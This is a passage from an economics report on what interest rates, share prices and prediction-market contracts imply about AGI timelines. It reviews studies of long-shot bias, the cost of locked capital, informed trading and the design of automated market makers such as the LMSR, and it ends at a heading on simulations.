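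In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that the real interest rate investors expect in the long run has risen about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day windows around AI releases, when AI news was clearest, the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on the statistical model, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. These windows cover only 75 of the 1,431 trading days in the sample, so investors may have become more optimistic about AI on other days.

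By contrast, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from technology companies' spending that the companies expect high growth, with large uncertainty, according to Andrews and Farboodi's summary. Bond investors may disagree with these companies, or they may share their hopes but want safe assets in case things go badly. Until economists can tell which is true, a low real rate is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

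### What share prices add

The share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret because they reflect even more influences. Chow and colleagues note that extinction would make shares worthless, that a government might seize a laboratory that developed AGI, and that the profits could go to a private company whose shares the public can't buy.

Faster growth could lower share prices overall. It raises future profits, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises r, the interest rate investors use to discount them. If profits grow forever at the same rate as consumption, g, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times next year's profits. The table assumes ρ is 4%.

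| Willingness to shift spending between years (σ) | Price when growth is 2% | Price when growth is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 times profits | 11 times profits |
| 1 | 25 times profits | 25 times profits |
| 2 | 33 times profits | 67 times profits |

Faster growth lowers prices relative to profits if σ is below 1 and raises them if σ is above 1. Economists disagree about which case is realistic, and Chow and colleagues cite one estimate as low as 0.1.

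Share prices are more useful for comparing companies. If the chipmaker Nvidia rises while the rest of the market stays flat, investors probably expect it to earn more from AI, but those earnings could come from selling chips for ordinary office software. Andrews and Farboodi found little unusual movement in either Nvidia's share price or the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, around the 30 model releases.

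## What prices and accounts show across many markets

Researchers can test these models on resolved contracts. To check for bias, they collect many contracts that traded at the same price, say 20 cents, and count how many resolved Yes. If far fewer than 20% did, the price was too high on average. To check for losses to informed traders, they work out who made money.

### Long contracts on Intrade

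The benchmark for long contracts is Page and Clemen's study of 512,612 transactions in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, by 4.7 percentage points at 20 cents and 7.4 at 80 cents.

The bias toward 50 cents was stronger in political markets, where events priced at 20 cents happened 10.9% of the time and events priced at 80 cents happened 92.8% of the time. Page and Clemen suggested that politics might attract more people trying to manipulate prices, but they did not test this.

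The bias was also stronger when a contract had more than 100 days left. Maresca puts it at 4.7 to 10.9 points for those contracts, at prices of 20 and 80 cents. But Page and Clemen report results for those contracts only in graphs. In their text, they give 4.7 points as the gap at 20 cents for all contracts, regardless of time left, and 10.9% as the frequency for political events. The size of the bias beyond 100 days is therefore less certain than Maresca's range implies.

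Page and Clemen also fitted a formula in which the bias grows with each remaining day. Maresca extended it to two years and got biases of more than 30 percentage points for events with true chances of 5% and 95%, which seemed implausible. For a contract with 1,294 days left, like Kalshi's on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, the published coefficients nonsensically imply that a higher price means a lower probability. The longest Intrade market in the sample lasted 649 days, about half as long.

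A patient trader could have profited from the bias. Page and Clemen tested a rule on the later half of their markets, buying Yes when its price was above 50 cents and No when the Yes price was below 50 cents. The rule returned 9.55% on average, ignoring the wait for the payout. A trader who discounted future money by 25% a year would have gained nothing, so the bias could survive if most traders were that impatient or had better uses for their money.

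### What near-certain contracts reveal

The Intrade results fit the theory of locked capital, but traders who overestimate unlikely events would produce the same pattern. Gebele and Matthes tried to measure the cost of waiting separately. Their model is:

P = E[X] · D(τ)

P is the price of a share and X is its payoff, either $1 or nothing, so E[X] is the probability that traders assign to winning. τ is the time until a winning share can be exchanged for cash, and D(τ) is today's value of a dollar paid at that time.

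A price of 60 cents could reflect a 60% chance with no discount for waiting, or a 65% chance with a discount of about 8%. We can't tell which from the price alone. But if a share is almost certain to pay, E[X] is close to 1 and the price is close to D(τ). If such a share costs 98 cents with 200 days to go, its buyers accept a return of about 3.8% a year.

Gebele and Matthes selected Polymarket contracts through the end of 2025 that lasted at least two weeks and had one side priced at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped any whose price later reversed sharply. The remaining contracts included one on whether the Earth is flat and others on whether US inflation would exceed levels far above the actual rate. For each length of time until resolution, they looked at the highest prices, where doubt should be lowest.

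The range of roughly 3% to 7% comes from the different cutoffs Gebele and Matthes used to define near-certainty. The very highest prices implied an average return of 3.06% a year, and two slightly looser cutoffs gave 4.36% and 6.89%.

They then tested whether these discounts could explain why distant contracts look underpriced. Among shares costing at least 90 cents, each extra 100 days of waiting added about 1.7 cents to the gap between the average payout and the price. Dividing each price by the estimated discount cut that increase by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on the cutoff. When they estimated the discounts from one set of events and applied them to another, the increase fell by 56% to 93%.

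The adjustment helped less with a larger set of about 507,000 daily prices. The table shows the root-mean-square gap between prices and the frequency of events.

| Time left | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment | Cut in squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 days | 5.6 points | 5.5 points | 1% |
| 30–60 days | 6.4 points | 6.2 points | 5% |
| 60–120 days | 5.7 points | 5.4 points | 12% |
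| 120–180 days | 7.7 points | 7.2 points | 12% |
| More than 180 days | 7.0 points | 6.3 points | 20% |

The adjustment helps most when the wait is longest, as the theory predicts. But even then, the typical gap is still more than six points.

### Doubt that looks like a discount

Traders also pay less for a near-certain share if they are not quite sure it will win. Suppose a share costs 95 cents a year before it would pay $1. If it is certain to win, the implied return for waiting is 5.3%. If traders see a 2% chance that it will lose, the return for waiting is only 3.2%, and the rest of the 5.3% reflects doubt. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt makes their estimates too high. Traders usually have more doubt about distant events, so doubt could also make the discount appear to grow with the wait.

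Dropping contracts whose prices later reversed also makes the remaining high-priced contracts look underpriced. Suppose 100 shares cost 95 cents each and 95 of them win, so the price was right. If researchers drop the five losers because their prices collapsed, the remaining shares all pay $1, and the price looks five cents too low even though it included no discount for waiting. A contract with more time left has more opportunity to collapse, so this filter may have created part of the pattern that researchers attributed to such a discount.

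If the discount measures the cost of waiting, it should rise and fall with the returns available elsewhere, but the evidence for this is weak. Over the whole period, the discount's correlation with interest rates on Aave, a crypto lending service, was 0.365, and its correlation with US Treasury yields was weaker.

Trades made after an event is over give cleaner evidence, because the outcome is no longer in doubt. Polymarket had a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Kostyantynivka by August 31, 2025. Russia did not, but holders of No shares had to wait until the next morning for formal resolution, and some sold at 99.9 cents to get their money sooner. The most successful buyer of such shares across Polymarket earned $23,616 from 34,994 trades, typically making four cents per trade and holding the shares for about an hour.

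So people pay to avoid waiting, even when they know they have won. But we can't tell from these trades how much they would charge to wait for years, because the smallest discount the order book allows is a tenth of a cent.

### From 96 cents to 45 cents

Applying the discount to both sides of an AGI contract produces probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 is priced at 45 cents for Yes and 55 cents for No. At 4% a year, a dollar paid at the contract's deadline is worth 87 cents today. Dividing each price by 0.87 gives a 52% chance of an announcement and a 63% chance of no announcement, for a total of 115%.

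The buyers also differ. Someone who pays 96 cents to bet that Jesus will not return this year is choosing an alternative to a savings account, while someone who pays 45 cents to bet on an AGI announcement could easily lose everything and may want a much higher return. If Gebele and Matthes have removed most of the doubt from their estimates, 3% to 7% is probably closer to the minimum return traders require for locking up money than to the return an AGI trader would want.

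### Linked outcomes and interest

If locked money lowers prices, releasing some of it early should raise them. This can be tested on Polymarket, where traders can exchange No shares for cash in events with several linked outcomes.

Suppose an event has five possible outcomes, four of which are almost ruled out, and a dollar paid at resolution is worth 96 cents today. A trader holds a No share on each of the four unlikely outcomes. At least three of these shares must win, and all four win if the fifth outcome happens, so together they pay the same as $3 plus a Yes share on the fifth outcome. Polymarket pays out the $3 immediately, and the Yes share is worth about 96 cents, for a total of $3.96. Each No share should then cost about 99 cents instead of 96, which cuts the discount from four cents to one. With eight outcomes, seven of them almost ruled out, the discount would be about 0.6 cents.

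Near-certain shares traded closer to $1 in linked markets than in other markets, and closer in events with six to eight outcomes than in events with three to five. The differences were clearest when the wait for payout was long. This is some of the best evidence that locked capital matters, since exchanging shares does not make anyone more certain of the outcome. But an event with eight outcomes may also include more very unlikely outcomes than an event with three, which would bring the highest No prices closer to $1 even if locked capital had no effect.

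In a linked market on the year of an AGI announcement, the exchange would not help someone who only wanted to buy Yes on 2029.

Near-certain shares were also closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket at most horizons, and their prices depended less on the time left until payout. This should happen if Kalshi's interest payments reduce the cost of waiting, but the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules. When Polymarket began paying 4% interest on selected long-dated contracts, the return implied by its prices did not clearly change.

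### Overpriced long shots with ten days left

Unlikely events can be overpriced even when waiting costs almost nothing. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded between 2021 and April 2025. They used the last price before each contract closed and, where available, daily prices from up to ten days earlier.

People who bought shares for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made small profits. A ten-day wait can't explain this, because even a trader who wanted 10% a year would need only about 0.3% more for it.

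Kalshi's records also show who posted each offer and who accepted it. Buyers who posted offers had an average return of −9.64%, compared with −31.46% for those who accepted them. Posting an offer was free, while accepting one carried a fee, which came to nearly 7% of the price of a five-cent share. But buyers who accepted offers also paid higher prices and bought more of the cheap shares that performed worst.

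Both groups can have large average losses because the averages count each purchase equally, regardless of its cost. Suppose 100 people buy Yes at 5 cents, 100 others buy No at 95 cents, and the event happens 3% of the time. Before fees, the Yes buyers lose on average $2 of their $5, a return of −40%. The No buyers gain the same $2 on their $95, a return of 2.1%. The average return is about −19%, though the two groups together lost nothing. The return per dollar on Kalshi was therefore much better than these averages suggest.

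Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree and slightly overestimate the chances of unlikely events. In their preferred version, the average trader shifts each probability 9% of the way toward 50%, so an event with a 5% chance seems 9% likely. Without this error, the model wrongly predicts that people who posted offers would make their highest returns on cheap shares.

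If a price equaled this average belief, the true chance would be about 8% for a contract at 12 cents, like Polymarket's on AGI before 2027, and about 43% for one at 44 cents. This kind of misjudgment matters most for contracts on AGI arriving very soon and makes little difference to prices near 50 cents.

On Kalshi, the bias was strongest in the fifth of contracts with the lowest volume, but it was also present in each of the other four fifths and did not keep shrinking as volume rose. Page and Clemen found no significant link between volume and bias on Intrade either. Asterisk's finding that heavily traded long contracts were more accurate does not necessarily conflict with this, since accuracy also depends on how much traders know. It would be risky to assume that paying for more trading will correct a biased price.

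Skilled traders have reasons not to correct the bias. People who posted offers and bought shares at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%. The sums available were also small, with even the busiest tenth of contracts averaging only $526,245 each in lifetime volume.

### Who pays for informed trading

The advantage of posting offers is surprising if informed traders are taking the best ones. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) directly measured what traders who post offers lose to informed traders, using 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They compared contracts about a single company or person with contracts on broad subjects such as inflation or stock indexes, where inside information should be rarer.

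Traders could bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. After a relative mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members bet on No, and the price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. The contract resolved No. Across the sample, trades moved prices more in single-name contracts than in broad ones, and almost all of the movement was permanent, as expected when trades carry information.

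In standard theory, market makers need much wider spreads to survive such trading. Spreads were only slightly wider on single-name contracts, yet market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on them, compared with 0.82 cents on broad ones. They gained 16.34 cents per contract on the 63.4% of single-name contracts they won and lost 23.13 cents per contract on the rest.

Market makers profited from people who overpaid for Yes shares. In single-name contracts, these shares cost more than they were worth at every price level. Market makers sold to the buyers and usually held the other side until the contract resolved. They lost money to informed traders, but made more than enough from enthusiastic Yes buyers to cover those losses.

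The OpenAI contract names a company, so its Yes buyers may overpay too. At 44 cents, this would push the price up, as would a lean toward 50 cents. At 62 cents, where Kalshi's contract on AGI before 2029 stood in April, overpaying would still push the price up but a lean toward 50 would push it down, so the net effect could go either way.

An AGI market may also lack enough enthusiastic buyers to attract market makers. A market maker who earned 1.91 cents on a 50-cent position held for 1,294 days would make about 1% a year, before any interest. A sponsor might have to pay market makers for tying up their money even if nobody had inside information.

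Polymarket's accounts show a similar pattern. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of the profits. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), a discussion with three of the researchers, reports that about 40% of users made money. The top group was therefore about 0.4% of all users.

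Concentrated profits do not prove that the winners know more. Suppose 1,000 people bet $10 each on separate coin tosses, and one more person bets $100,000. If the large bet wins, that person will take about 95% of the winnings by luck. Akey and colleagues found that success in one month only modestly predicted success in the next, and even this modest link could come from the way accounts enter and leave the sample.

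Gómez-Cram and colleagues tried to separate skill from luck by looking for persistent profits, and credited about 3% of accounts with most of the movement in prices toward the truth. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that these accounts and the market makers together took just over 30% of profits, and that 44% of the skilled accounts still qualified as skilled in later data. Their share of profits is smaller than Akey's 76.5% at least partly because a ranking by profit includes large winners who were merely lucky. Gómez-Cram adds in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that most accounts lose money to this minority without making prices more accurate.

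Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tended to post offers, while unsuccessful ones accepted them. In the Glosten–Milgrom model, informed traders always accept offers, but on Polymarket many of the best-informed people may be posting them and waiting for others to make mistakes.

A sponsor who posts offers could still lose money in a market where traders who post offers profit on average. Successful traders can cancel their offers when news arrives, but if a sponsor leaves the same offers in place, anyone who reads the news first can trade at the old prices.

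Akey and colleagues concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits, but insiders may still matter in some categories. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that long-shot bets on military events won 52% of the time. But on Kalshi, long shots won less often than their prices implied. The sponsor of an AGI market should therefore worry more about who might know the answer to its particular question than about the average loss to informed traders.

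### Distant questions are also harder

The price of a contract several years from resolution may be wrong because money is locked up, or because little is known about the answer. In Gebele and Matthes's data, the average Brier score, where lower is better, rose from 0.032 in the last 30 days to 0.107 when more than 180 days remained. Scores could rise this much without any bias, since a forecaster who says 97% and is right 97% of the time scores 0.029, while one who says 88% and is right 88% of the time scores 0.106.

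Calibration is a better test of locked capital because it doesn't penalize uncertainty. A weather forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can say 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated. But difficult questions can also make people less calibrated. Page and Clemen cite research in which people start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance, then adjust too little for what they know. On a yes/no question they start at 50%, so ignorance can push prices toward 50%, just as locked capital can.

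Following one contract over time doesn't solve the problem, because information accumulates as the wait for the payout gets shorter. Page and Clemen concede that better information could also explain why calibration improves near the end of a contract. They show only that locked capital is enough to produce the pattern.

A cleaner test would offer two contracts on the same event, with the same rules and deadline, and pay interest on only one. Both would be equally hard to predict, so a consistent difference in price would point to the cost of waiting. Comparing Kalshi with Polymarket is a weaker test because too much else differs between them. Studying one exchange before and after it starts paying interest takes years. Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so when Maresca wrote in February 2026, no contract longer than about a year and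 a half could have run its full term with interest.

Even without interest, resolved contracts that lasted several years are scarce. Bürgi and colleagues' prices cover only each contract's last ten days, and Gebele and Matthes put everything beyond 180 days in one group. Detecting a bias as large as Intrade's at 20 cents with the usual statistical confidence would take roughly 290 independent contracts at that price.

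AGI contracts will not produce that many independent results soon. Kalshi's contracts on an AGI announcement before 2029, 2030 and 2031 all depend on the same event. If nobody announces AGI before 2031, all three will resolve No, and together they will provide little more evidence about the accuracy of long-term prices than one contract would.

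## How automated market makers turn a fixed sum into liquidity

A sponsor can pay for more trading in an AGI contract without knowing how biased its price is. One way is to fund an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which Robin Hanson developed from a method of paying a single forecaster.

### From a scoring rule to a market

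The logarithmic scoring rule pays a forecaster b × ln(r) plus a constant, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened and b sets the size of the stakes. Leaving out the constant, someone who thinks an event has a chance p and reports r expects to receive:

b × [p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]

A forecaster's expected payment is highest when the reported probability, r, equals the probability they believe, p, so they have an incentive to report honestly. But a sponsor who consults ten forecasters has to pay each of them and may get ten different answers.

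Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, avoids both problems by having forecasters share one scoring rule. Anyone can replace the current forecast, provided they take over the payment due to the previous forecaster. A person who changes the probability of an outcome from r₀ to r₁ therefore receives this amount if the outcome happens:

b ln(r₁) − b ln(r₀) = b ln(r₁/r₀)

The newcomer can't change r₀, so they still do best by reporting honestly. The payments between forecasters cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one, however many people took part.

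Suppose the sponsor of a yes/no market sets b at $1,000 and opens at 50%. A trader who raises the forecast to 80% gains 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5), or $470, if the event happens. If it doesn't, the trader loses 1,000 × ln(0.5/0.2), or $916, because the probability of No fell from 50% to 20%. Changing the forecast this way is the same as buying 1,386 Yes shares for $916, which would also gain $470 (1,386 − 916) if the event happens and lose $916 if it doesn't.

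To sell shares, the market maker needs a formula for their cost. Let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that traders hold, pᵢ its price, and C a running total of what traders have paid, counted from a suitable starting figure. If outcome i happens, traders collect qᵢ dollars, and the scoring rule requires that:

qᵢ − C = b ln(pᵢ)

Rearranging gives pᵢ = exp((qᵢ − C)/b). The prices of all the outcomes must add up to $1, which determines C:

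C = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. In the example, C rises from 1,000 × ln(2), or $693, to 1,000 × ln(5), or $1,609, so the trader pays $916. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) finds the cost function more natural for running a market and the scoring rule more convenient for analyzing the sponsor's losses.

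### What the sponsor can lose

*LOPMM* (2026) gives the sponsor's loss as b × ln(closing price/opening price), using the prices of the outcome that happened. The closing price can't exceed $1, so if n outcomes open at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, which is $693 for a yes/no market with b at $1,000. Gnosis' *LMSR Primer* solves the formula for b when the sponsor has a fixed budget. A budget of $10,000 for a yes/no market allows a b of about $14,400.

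The limit holds "even if traders are perfectly informed", according to *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016). For example, an insider who knows the event will happen and finds the price at 50 cents can spend $3,912 pushing it to 99 cents. The insider makes a profit of $683 and could make at most another $10 by buying more shares.

If another trader has already moved the price to 80 cents, the insider's profit depends on whether that trader was right.

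| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trader who moved the price from 50¢ to 80¢ | +$470 | −$916 |
| Insider who then moves it to the truth | +$223 | +$1,609 |
| Sponsor | −$693 | −$693 |

When the event doesn't happen, the insider collects the sponsor's $693 and the earlier trader's $916. The trader paid that $916 in advance, so the sponsor owes nothing beyond the $693, but the subsidy doesn't protect other traders from insiders.

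The subsidy can also go to people who add no information. An automated market maker keeps offering the old price until somebody trades, so if the price is 44 cents when OpenAI announces AGI, the first person to react can make up to $821. The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests that a sponsor might reduce b after key information becomes public, since the sponsor no longer needs to pay for it. This would save money only if the sponsor acted before the fastest trader.

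A badly chosen opening price wastes money too. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) shows that sponsors minimize their expected loss by opening at the probability they believe. Suppose a sponsor opens an AGI contract at 50% when Polymarket's price for the same event is 12%, and 12% is about right. Traders will move the price down to 12%, and the sponsor will lose $326 on average to get a price Polymarket had already published.

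The $693 limit applies only to a market that opens at 50%. An overconfident sponsor who opens it at 1% could lose up to 1,000 × ln(100), or $4,605, if the event happens. Any sponsor who opens at a price other than 50% should budget for the loss if the least likely outcome happens.

### What a larger subsidy buys

The subsidy makes the price in a thin market much harder to move. In the earlier example of a thin AGI order book, a $20 purchase moved the displayed price from 30% to 40%. With an LMSR and b set to $1,000, the same $20 would move it from 30% to 31.4%.

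A subsidized market maker also overcomes the problem Milgrom and Stokey identified, since traders can all expect to gain when a sponsor expects to lose. One informed person is enough for trading to start. In an ordinary market, the price can't reflect what that person knows if everyone else realizes they know less and so refuses to trade.

A trader's possible profit is proportional to b. A trader who believes the chance is 80% expects to gain $193 by moving the price from 50 to 80 cents with b at $1,000, and $1,927 with b at $10,000. The larger sum could pay for research that the smaller one couldn't. But the trader also has to put up $9,163 instead of $916, so the expected return is 21% either way.

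Raising b, and with it the subsidy, doesn't compensate traders for locking up their money for years. Suppose a contract has 3.54 years left and pays no interest, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If the trader expects a share to pay 80 cents on average, it is worth buying at up to about 70 cents, however large b is. A larger subsidy increases the number of shares available between 50 and 70 cents, but it doesn't improve the return on a share at 71 cents. If the trader requires 10% a year, the limit falls to about 57 cents.

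The wait also makes research much more expensive to subsidize. Suppose a study costs a trader $1,000 and is equally likely to raise their estimate from 50% to 80% or lower it to 20%. The table shows how much the sponsor must risk for the trader to break even, assuming the trader cares only about expected profit and nobody else trades first.

| Return the trader requires | Highest price paid for a share worth 80¢ on average | Trader's expected gain in today's money, if b is $1,000 | Sponsor's maximum loss needed to pay for the study |
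|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 80¢ | $193 | $3,600 |
| 4% a year | 70¢ | $79 | $8,800 |
| 10% a year | 57¢ | $10 | $69,000 |

The third column accounts for what the trader could have earned elsewhere. A sponsor can make the research worthwhile by raising b enough, but a trader who believes the probability is 80% will still stop buying at 57 cents. Paying interest on the locked money would change the price at which the trader stops.

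For the same reason, the opening price matters more in a long contract. If every trader put the probability at 80% and required a return of 4% a year, nobody would correct an opening price between 70 and 83 cents. The published forecast could then be just the sponsor's guess.

A very large b has a similar effect, because traders may not have enough money to move the price. With b at $100,000, moving the price from 50 to 80 cents would cost $91,629, more than the total traded on Polymarket's 2026 AGI contract by June. A trader with $500 could raise the price only from 50 to 50.25 cents.

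### Liquidity that adjusts to trading

Sponsors have to choose b before they know how many people will trade. Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010), in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, call this "more art than science". They also object that b never changes, so the millionth dollar moves the price as easily as the first. Their design makes b grow with the number of shares outstanding:

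b = α × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

Othman and colleagues proved that no formula of this type can simultaneously keep the prices of all outcomes adding up to $1, charge the same total however a buyer divides an order, and make prices harder to move as the market grows. They gave up the fixed sum of $1. With α at 0.05, a Yes share and a No share together cost up to $1.07, and the extra cents work like a commission.

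A sponsor can start such a market with almost no money at risk, but its price will be extremely easy to move at first. An AGI market might take a long time to get past that stage. With α at 0.05, b reaches $1,000 only when 20,000 shares are outstanding. In the six days that Struct recorded, traders exchanged about 330 shares of Polymarket's AGI contract. At that rate, reaching 20,000 would take about a year, even if every trade created new shares.

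The design can make a profit whatever the outcome, provided trading ends while the outcome is still reasonably uncertain. An AGI contract with a deadline is unlikely to meet that condition, because its price should fall toward zero as time runs out or jump toward $1 after an announcement.

Liquidity based on total volume also "cannot respond to regime changes", according to *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (2026). The paper proposes a market maker that combines several cost functions, each suited to a different level of liquidity, and shifts between them as it learns from the market. This might suit a contract that is quiet for months and busy after a model launch. But 11 trades in six days would give the market maker little to learn from. A sudden burst of trading could also come from people who have just heard the news, and a market maker that responded by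 offering more shares would lose more to them.

### Pools and their depositors

A constant-product pool takes deposits from anyone instead of relying on one sponsor. Each dollar deposited creates one Yes share and one No share. Traders can swap one kind for the other as long as the number of Yes shares in the pool times the number of No shares stays the same.

A pool with 1,000 Yes shares and 1,000 No shares sets the price of each at 50 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of Yes is 80% can put in 1,000 No shares and take out 500 Yes shares, because the product of the two share counts must stay the same (500 × 2,000 = 1,000 × 1,000). The price of Yes is then 80 cents, and the pool is worth (500 × $0.80) + (2,000 × $0.20), or $800. Its depositors put in $1,000, so they have lost $200.

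As the outcome becomes certain, traders take the winning shares out of the pool and leave the worthless ones. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu, 2026) shows that a pool like this ends up worth nothing if it charges no fees and traders keep its price accurate to the end. The LMSR works the same way, and its $693 is the value of an equivalent pool when the price is 50 cents.

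Depositors in a fee-free pool are therefore paying a subsidy, even if they don't mean to. Fees can repay them only if enough people trade. A 2% fee on the $78,000 traded in Polymarket's AGI contract by June would have raised $1,560, which could cover the losses of only a small pool and would leave depositors little to make up for the interest they could have earned elsewhere.

The designs also spread the same money differently across prices. With $693, an LMSR at 50 cents lets a trader buy about 40 shares before the price moves by a cent, compared with 28 for a constant-product pool. The pool offers less at 50 cents because more of its liquidity is at prices near zero and $1.

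The *pm-AMM*, a design from the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, suits events decided by something like the score in a basketball game. If the score is close near the end, each basket moves the price a long way, and traders profit from offers that are seconds out of date. The pool therefore lowers its liquidity over time, keeping it proportional to the square root of the time left. On a contract with 1,294 days to run, liquidity would fall to 71% of its starting level by halfway and to 15% with 30 days left. With this schedule, depositors would lose half their money on average, instead of all of it.

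Paradigm warns that its model doesn't suit markets on one-time surprises, such as whether an earthquake will happen by a certain date. An AGI announcement seems closer to an earthquake than to a basketball game, because it could come at any time. The first trader to react could take most of what was left in the pool. Withdrawing money near the deadline would do little for depositors if the announcement came two years earlier.

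Moallemi and colleagues let the sponsor choose how to spread its losses over the contract's life. In two of their examples, the sponsor loses a quarter of the budget on average by the end. Half of that loss comes in the first half of the contract's life under a steady schedule, compared with two-thirds under a front-loaded one. Front-loading could make sense for a market on AGI if an early forecast would help people prepare. However, their model assumes that prices move gradually and interest rates are zero, so it doesn't account for sudden announcements or traders who want compensation for waiting.

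### One reserve for many long shots

A trader who sells a Yes share at 5 cents has to lock up 95 cents to guarantee the payout. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) reports that 93% of active Polymarket markets with one side below 5 cents could not fill an order for 100,000 shares on that side at less than twice the midpoint price.

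One proposal is to back many such contracts with a single reserve, as an insurer does with fire policies. If 100 independent events each have a 2% chance, $1 in the reserve can support about $55 of claims. If the seller had to hold enough to pay every claim, the same $1 could support only about $1.02. There is a small risk that too many events happen together, in which case winners receive only part of their payout.

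Li and colleagues found that the outcomes of 907 resolved markets on rare events were consistent with independence. The outcomes of AI contracts would probably be correlated. One breakthrough could lead OpenAI to announce AGI, another company to do the same and a model to pass several difficult tests, all within a few months. The reserve would then have to pay many claims at once, just when traders most wanted assurance that it could.

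### Why the large exchanges use order books

Polymarket started with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book. According to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), Polymarket said it switched to tighten spreads, let traders name their own price, and add markets without subsidizing each one. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the major platforms now rely on order books.

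Order books work well when people compete to post offers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that an automated market maker is worth its cost when there are few people to trade with, but becomes unnecessary once there are many. AGI contracts are good candidates for one by that standard, since every recent trade that Struct listed involved one of the same two accounts.

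A modest subsidy could narrow the gap between buying and selling prices on Kalshi's contract on AGI before 2029. An LMSR with b set to $1,000 and a current price of 60 cents would sell 100 Yes shares for an average of 61.2 cents each, or buy 100 for 58.8. The gap for an order of that size would shrink to 2.4 cents, from at least 9 cents in April. With an opening price of 60 cents, the sponsor could lose up to $511 if the event happened and $916 if it didn't.

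The exchange could keep its order book. A sponsor's program could post the automated market maker's offers as ordinary orders, such as 42 Yes shares for sale between 60 and 61 cents, and update them after each trade. Unlike the basic LMSR, the program could also cancel its offers when news arrived. *Integrating Market Makers, Limit Orders, and Continuous Trade in Prediction Markets* considers combining an automated market maker and an order book in one market, so that traders who dislike the automated price can leave an order at a price they prefer.

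### One market maker for every deadline

Kalshi treats each AGI deadline as a separate contract, which let its displayed price for 2029 exceed its price for 2030. A single LMSR covering all the dates prevents this inconsistency by selling shares in periods that don't overlap and pricing each deadline by adding up the prices of the periods before it.

The prices Solflare displayed for an OpenAI announcement imply a 15% chance before 2027, 11% during 2027, 18% during 2028 or 2029, and 56% after 2029 or never. Suppose these are the opening prices and b is $1,000. A trader who wants to bet on an announcement before 2028 buys equal numbers of shares in the first two periods. Buying 641 of each costs $210 and changes the prices of an announcement before 2027, before 2028, and before 2030.

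| Deadline | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 40% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 55% |

The trade raises the probabilities of the two earlier periods by the same proportion and lowers those of the two later ones by the same proportion. Someone who has learned only about 2027 can make a narrower bet by buying shares in 2027 and selling shares in the period before it, in amounts chosen so that they neither gain nor lose if the announcement comes after 2027. This leaves the chance of an announcement before 2028 unchanged. Hanson proved that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule that always has this property when there are three or more outcomes.

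Combining the deadlines is also cheaper. With four equally priced periods, the sponsor can lose at most 1,000 × ln(4), or $1,386, compared with $2,079 for three separate yes/no markets that open at 50%. If the markets opened at Solflare's prices and those probabilities were right, the sponsor would lose an average of $1,161 on the combined market and $1,682 on the three separate ones by the time the outcome was known. At those opening prices, the sponsor of the combined market could still lose up to $2,207 if OpenAI made the announcement during 2027, the least likely period.

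Dividing the timeline into shorter periods costs the sponsor more, but the increase is gradual. Splitting ten years into months, with one extra outcome for "later or never", raises the maximum loss to about $4,800 if all outcomes start at equal prices. A sponsor can add dates after trading begins, but Hanson notes that this increases the expected cost because the final forecast can be more precise.

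Paradigm's *Distribution Markets* proposes a market where people trade over a continuous range of outcomes instead of separate periods. The market can restrict forecasts to simple shapes, such as a bell curve, to keep the calculations manageable. A bell curve is a poor fit for forecasts of AGI dates, because many forecasters would want to put some probability on "never" and spread the rest unevenly over several decades.

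## Simulations and laboratory tests of market rules

Maresca used simulated traders to compare markets where positions earned interest with markets where they didn't, since nobody can rerun a real market on AGI to make that comparison. The 400 simulated markets also differed in the time until payout and the probability of the event.

### Ten traders and a two-year wait

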